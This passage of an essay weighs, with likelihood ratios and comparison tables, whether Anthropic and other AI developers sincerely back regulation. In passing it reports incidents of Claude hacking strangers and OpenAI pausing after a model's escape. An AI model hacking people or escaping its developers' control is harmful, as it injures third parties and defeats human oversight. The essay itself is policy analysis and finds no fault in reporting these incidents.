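Now suppose the company announces both steps in one essay. A self-serving firm that took the first step for the praise would probably take the second for the same reason. If 80% of the self-serving firms that take the first step also take the second, and 90% of the sincere ones do, the second step's likelihood ratio is only 90/80, or 1.125:

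1/3 × 4 × 1.125 = 1.5

That is a probability of 60%, barely more than after the first step. Among 400 companies, the numbers would be:

| Companies | Sincere | Self-serving | Share that are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Took the first step | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Took both, if the steps are independent | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| Took both, if the same praise rewards both | 54 | 36 | 60% |

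Acts overlap when they share a cause, such as a scandal or a new law, or when they bring the same publicity. The simplest way to handle overlap is to group the acts by cause, estimate one likelihood ratio for each group, and multiply only those ratios. Amodei's November essay announced a training delay, a 14-day wait and a transfer of staff, which an aide should judge as one large act. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began earlier and for other reasons, so it belongs in a separate group.

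A company's failure to support a bill is also evidence. Suppose 70% of sincere firms and 30% of self-serving ones would have used some opportunity to support a bill, and the company let it pass. The aide then multiplies the odds that the company is sincere by 3/7, because 30% of sincere firms and 70% of self-serving ones would also have let it pass. The 80% estimate falls to 63%, and the 60% estimate falls to 39%. This applies only if the company knew about the opportunity and its support might have mattered. If a company stays silent on ten bills because of one decision to stay out of state politics, the ten silences should count as one.

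### The lists that Calvin and Amodei drew up

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine things it had done. Amodei replied with his own list of choices from the past year, which he called "very costly to us commercially". According to the text Mowshowitz reproduces, he argued that these choices far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

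Weighing one list against the other is a poor way to judge motives, because a company can spend a great deal on things that any rival would also have bought. The better question for each item is whether a self-serving firm would have done the same. Calvin's nine items fall into five groups:

| Conduct that Calvin criticised | Would a self-serving firm have done it? | Effect on the chance of sincerity |
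|---|---|---|
| Starting a chip team, signing $500 billion of computing deals, spending heavily to speed up AI research, and letting Claude lead 26% of AI development tasks | Yes, but so would a sincere firm that thought it had to stay at the frontier | Almost none |
| Dropping the promise to stop alone, and writing a weaker compliance framework | Yes | Lowers it |
| Telling Congress that a misconfiguration best explained incidents in which Claude hacked strangers, then backtracking | Yes, though a sincere firm might have believed it | Lowers it slightly |
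| Commenting that "you can't do safety from second place" | Yes, and so would a sincere believer in Amodei's strategy | Almost none |
| Sending Congress the draft bill | Yes | Lowers it |

Amodei dismissed the items in the first row as ordinary business that predated his call to pace the frontier. He has a point as far as motives go, although people who fear faster AI have good reason to object to all of them. His own examples also vary a lot in what they prove:

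| Act that Amodei cited | Would a self-serving firm have done it? | Effect on the chance of sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to pass SB 53 | Probably, because the law cost Anthropic little | Almost none |
| Strict biological safeguards | It would have had some, but probably looser ones | Raises it slightly |
| Delaying the general release of Mythos | Many would have sold it | Raises it |
| Proposing a blocking power in the June essay | Yes, because no such law was close to passing | Almost none |
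| Resisting the Pentagon over military uses of its models | Probably not | Raises it most |
| Supporting export controls | Often, because they hold back Chinese rivals | Almost none |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Some would, to please Washington | Raises it slightly |
| Publishing long risk reports and system cards | Mostly, since laws now require much of this | Almost none |
| Giving 5% of its shares to a charitable fund | Probably not, but the gift has little to do with regulation | Almost none |

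Several of these verdicts are debatable. Amodei later gave a fuller account of SB 53, which 凤凰网 translates. He said the bill's author had to weaken it to keep at least one large AI company besides Anthropic neutral, and that its passage let Anthropic push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Support for those bills would be much better evidence than support for SB 53, and legislators in the five states could say what Anthropic asked them for.

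Biological safeguards cost sales because a filter that blocks dangerous questions also blocks some from legitimate biologists, who can switch to a competitor. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had seen worrying results in tests of how far its models could help with biological weapons, and had blocked possible attempts to misuse the models. But an attack that investigators traced to Claude could ruin Anthropic, so a self-serving company would also want a good filter. Only strictness beyond what such a company would choose for its own protection is evidence about Anthropic's motives.

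Export controls may deserve a little more weight than the table gives them. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI was dropping its support for them, which is odd if the controls simply enrich American developers.

The dispute with the Pentagon is Amodei's best example because few companies would choose to fight such a powerful customer, but it is limited evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic was among several developers that had banned military uses of their models and later sought defence partnerships. The dispute was also about how a customer used Anthropic's models, and a company can insist on its own rules without wanting the government to regulate it.

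To turn all this into a probability, an aide could group the informative items by cause and add the two main steps that Anthropic has taken to open itself up and slow itself down. The ratios here are guesses, and anyone who disagrees can substitute others:

| Evidence about Anthropic | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | | 25% |
| Dispute with the Pentagon | 2 | 40% |
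| Delayed Mythos release and biological safeguards | 1.5 | 50% |
| Weaker safety policy and compliance framework | 0.6 | 38% |
| Draft bill | 0.5 | 23% |
| Outside evaluators and delayed training | 2 | 38% |

The Mythos delay and the biological safeguards are in the same row because both came from a fear of misuse. The evaluators and the training delay are together in another row because Amodei presented them as parts of a single plan. A fuller table would include Anthropic's election spending and its opposition to the Illinois liability shield.

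The result depends heavily on individual guesses. If the aide thinks sincere companies were four times as likely as self-serving ones to resist the Pentagon, the final figure rises to 55%. If the aide thinks any company in Anthropic's position would have resisted, because its staff would have revolted had it given in, the ratio is 1 and the figure falls to 23%. Anyone who is certain that Anthropic is sincere, or that it is self-serving, must have a very firm view of one or two of its acts.

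### The race to the top

Amodei told Calvin that much of what Calvin criticised follows from a strategy Anthropic has held for years, the "race to the top", which is based on the idea that one company can improve the whole industry by example. In his November essay, Amodei describes three ways this can happen. First, competitors can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Second, good practices attract recruits, and sometimes customers and favourable coverage, so competitors feel pressure to match them. Third, detailed public analysis of the risks helps outsiders oversee all the companies.

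He thinks the pressure on competitors is "very strong", and that people underestimate it because it works through many separate decisions. If he is right, Anthropic gets back some of what it gives up by adopting its safety practices, which makes them better policy but weaker evidence of sincerity.

Suppose outside audits cost a developer $50 million a year. If a reputation for welcoming auditors brings in recruits and customers worth $60 million, a rival that cares only about profit should copy the audits, which is what Amodei wants. But once self-serving companies buy audits too, nobody can use the audits to identify which companies are sincere. If the reputation is worth only $20 million, a developer must value safety at more than $30 million to keep paying. The audits would then be good evidence of sincerity, but competition wouldn't push other companies to adopt them.

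The first company to adopt a practice may deserve more credit than those that copy it, because it has to act before anyone knows whether the practice will benefit the company. It deserves less credit if it was confident from the start that the practice would attract the best engineers.

The race also has a limit. A developer that waited a year would probably lose far more customers than it gained recruits, so no rival would copy it. Only a law could make the whole industry wait that long, so a developer's support for expensive laws is better evidence of its sincerity than its voluntary good practices are.

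In his commentary on the November essay, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races, one to the top and one to superintelligence, and drawing other companies into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, and especially because Amodei concedes that the race to the top can work even if a company isn't in the lead.

Mowshowitz also doubts the evidence from recruits. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, and may therefore claim that its safety practices attracted them. When that person repeats the claim to a company they turned down, as Amodei asks recruits to do, the company overestimates how much the practices matter. Mowshowitz thinks the effects of this are usually good, but Anthropic may gain less from its practices than Amodei believes.

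Amodei admits to "a real tension", because leading the industry gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds everyone up. He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe version. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long and mostly hostile analysis, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. CA23 thinks Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to do safety research, and expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would later sacrifice less than the plan suggests.

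### When a company believes in itself

Sincere companies are harder to tell from self-serving ones when altruism gives them a reason to protect their competitive position. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left about three months before publishing the letter, writes that the company began from a sincere belief that the world would be better off if people who understood the risks were the ones developing AI. But anyone who thinks Anthropic is likelier than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can then use that reason to justify compromises on safety. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a case it took to make any decision that might cause Anthropic to lose its position. In Zarkesh's account, the company was at first unsure whether to do research on AI capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near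 the frontier without advancing it, and finally came to see advancing it as desirable.

A company that thinks the world is safer when it wins counts its rivals' losses as a public benefit. In the payoff formula for endorsing a bill, its gain from burdens on rivals (G) becomes part of the value it puts on the public benefit (V). A legislator should therefore expect it to support and oppose the same bills as a self-serving company, although its motives are different. Its support also fails the definition of sincere support, because it would stop supporting a rule that made it lose the lead.

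A large group of critics united over that danger in November. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which went online on November 18, just before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories say that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023.

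Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) lists the three charges in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026): that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its promises to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. An aide who has already counted the weaker safety policy and the draft bill would be counting them twice by lowering the estimate again for the second and third charges. The first charge is weaker evidence than it seems, because any developer selling shares would tell investors that its models were speeding up its research.

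The thousand signatures also aren't independent pieces of evidence, since most signatories presumably read the same few documents. Some have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin runs another AI company. But the coalition includes both people who want AI development to stop and people who want it to go faster, so its suspicion of Anthropic doesn't depend on one view of the technology.

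In his December post, Amodei answers the charge about self-serving regulation, although he was replying to a different critic. By his account in 凤凰网, he studied public choice economics while working on SB 1047 in 2024. He concluded that regulatory capture is real in some industries, but that the way critics apply it to AI makes almost no sense. He also says that an investor threatened him to make Anthropic oppose the bill outright, and that he called the governor to repeat Anthropic's cautious support. A private call earns no public goodwill at the time, so the call would be good evidence of sincerity if the governor's office confirmed it.

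The statement's organisers say it singles out Anthropic because no other developer presents itself as an AI safety company. That is a fair reason to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, but a legislator who wants to know whose support to rely on has to ask every developer the same questions.

### Six developers on six tests

In the table below, "met" means the company did what the test requires, and "partly met" means it did so with an important limit. "Not met" means it did the opposite, and "no evidence" means nothing on record is strong evidence either way. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI.

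| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs rules that would hurt it | Partly met: backed SB 53 in time, at little cost | Partly met: backed Illinois audits | Not met: opposed SB 1047 | Not met: opposed SB 1047 | No evidence | Partly met: Musk backed SB 1047 |
| Accepts outside enforcement | Partly met: hosts METR, but can dismiss it | Partly met: allowed a three-week outside test | Partly met: joined METR's pilot | Partly met: joined METR's pilot | No evidence beyond the EU code | No evidence beyond the EU safety chapter |
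| Accepts liability | Partly met: opposed the Illinois shield, wants negligence | Not met: backed the bill with the shield | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Delays its own products | Met: postponed training by at least six weeks | Partly met: paused twice, once after a model's escape | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Lobbies as it speaks | Partly met: open on SB 1047, but its private draft was weaker | Partly met: European paper fairly consistent but private | No evidence | Met: openly opposes state rules | No evidence | No evidence |
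| Keeps expensive commitments | Partly met: kept its trust, dropped its promise to stop | Partly met: kept nonprofit control, broke its computing promise | Partly met: made its framework depend on rivals | No evidence | No evidence | Not met: late framework, dropped benefit status |

Musk's entry in the first row is based on a single public comment. In August 2024, while SB 1047 was pending, he said California should probably pass it. The bill would have covered his own company, but it would also have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

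Two cells are marked "met", Meta's because it openly asked for lighter rules and Anthropic's because it gave up some of its lead. These are quite different actions, and adding up the cells would treat them as equal.

Anthropic has the strongest record of the six, partly because it has taken public positions that others avoided. For example, The Information reports that Anthropic has split from Google and OpenAI over compulsory evaluation in Massachusetts. For OpenAI, an aide might assign a likelihood ratio of 0.5 to the liability bill, 0.7 to the broken computing promise, and 1.5 to the Illinois audits and outside testing together. These ratios would lower an initial estimate of 25% to about 15%. They are guesses too, and OpenAI's defenders would argue that compulsory audits should get a higher ratio.

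The same arithmetic leaves Microsoft at the assumed starting figure of 25%, well above OpenAI, because Microsoft has given observers too little evidence to change it. That isn't a reason to trust Microsoft more. When Meta openly argues against a rule, it isn't claiming to support it, so the question of sincerity hardly arises.

A ranking of developers' safety practices would look different from a ranking of their sincere support for regulation. In July, the Future of Life Institute placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, moved Meta up from sixth to fourth overall, and dropped xAI from fourth to seventh and gave it a failing grade.

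### How these judgements go wrong

The easiest mistake is to let the company choose the evidence. Amodei picked acts that reflected well on Anthropic, as anyone would in an argument, and Calvin picked ones that didn't. Suppose a self-serving company makes the public-spirited choice 15% of the time. After 20 decisions it will have about three good examples, and a reader who sees only those will think well of it. The sign of this mistake is a list drawn entirely from the company's own announcements. To avoid it, an aide can first list every major bill and every kept or broken promise from the past year, then find out what the company did about each.

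An observer can also penalize the company that discloses most, as InfluenceMap's scoring can. This may have happened if the company with the worst score also has the most documents in the file. Anthropic's critics could quote METR's findings because Anthropic gave METR access and gave up its veto over publication. When a company publishes something unflattering that it could have hidden, the aide should judge the fact and the disclosure separately, since the disclosure counts in the company's favor even if the fact counts against it.

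Scoring systems can similarly favour one kind of company. The French developer Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, complained in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the method penalises open-weight developers because their customers add many of the safety controls themselves. Mistral has an interest in saying so, but an aide could check this by identifying which scorecard items an open-weight developer could meet in principle.

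Views within a company also differ. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks well and were "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). By late July, 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta had signed the employees' statement on competitive pressure. The signatories included Meta's chief AI scientist, although Meta spends heavily to elect politicians who favour the industry.

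Anyone who treats a company as one person will see every such difference as a lie or a plot. In a sceptical blog post, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) includes Coxon's resignation in a series of events that ended with Amodei's September essay, and says of the whole series that "it is the product". But Coxon was attacking the company, and went on to speak at a protest outside its offices. If praise, criticism and resignations would all count as confirmation that Anthropic was marketing itself, none of them can be evidence that it was. It is more useful to ask who can commit the company. An employee's signature binds nobody else, whereas a chief executive's decision to delay training binds everyone at the company until the chief executive or the board reverses it.

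The last error gets worse with time because companies learn how to pass the tests, as Rosenstock warned. Amodei already defends Anthropic by listing what it has given up through its choices. In the first example, if the share of self-serving firms that take the step grew from 15% to 45%, the step would raise the aide's estimate to only 31% instead of 57%.

A company that is only performing support for regulation tends to make its sacrifices just before a vote, a share sale or the release of a scorecard. Those sacrifices also tend to match the wording of well-known checklists, while the company neglects matters that nobody scores. Older acts are therefore especially valuable evidence, as are private ones that came to light by accident. An aide can also ask the company for something that no checklist mentions, such as its internal forecast of what a bill would cost it, and allow a week for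 the answer.
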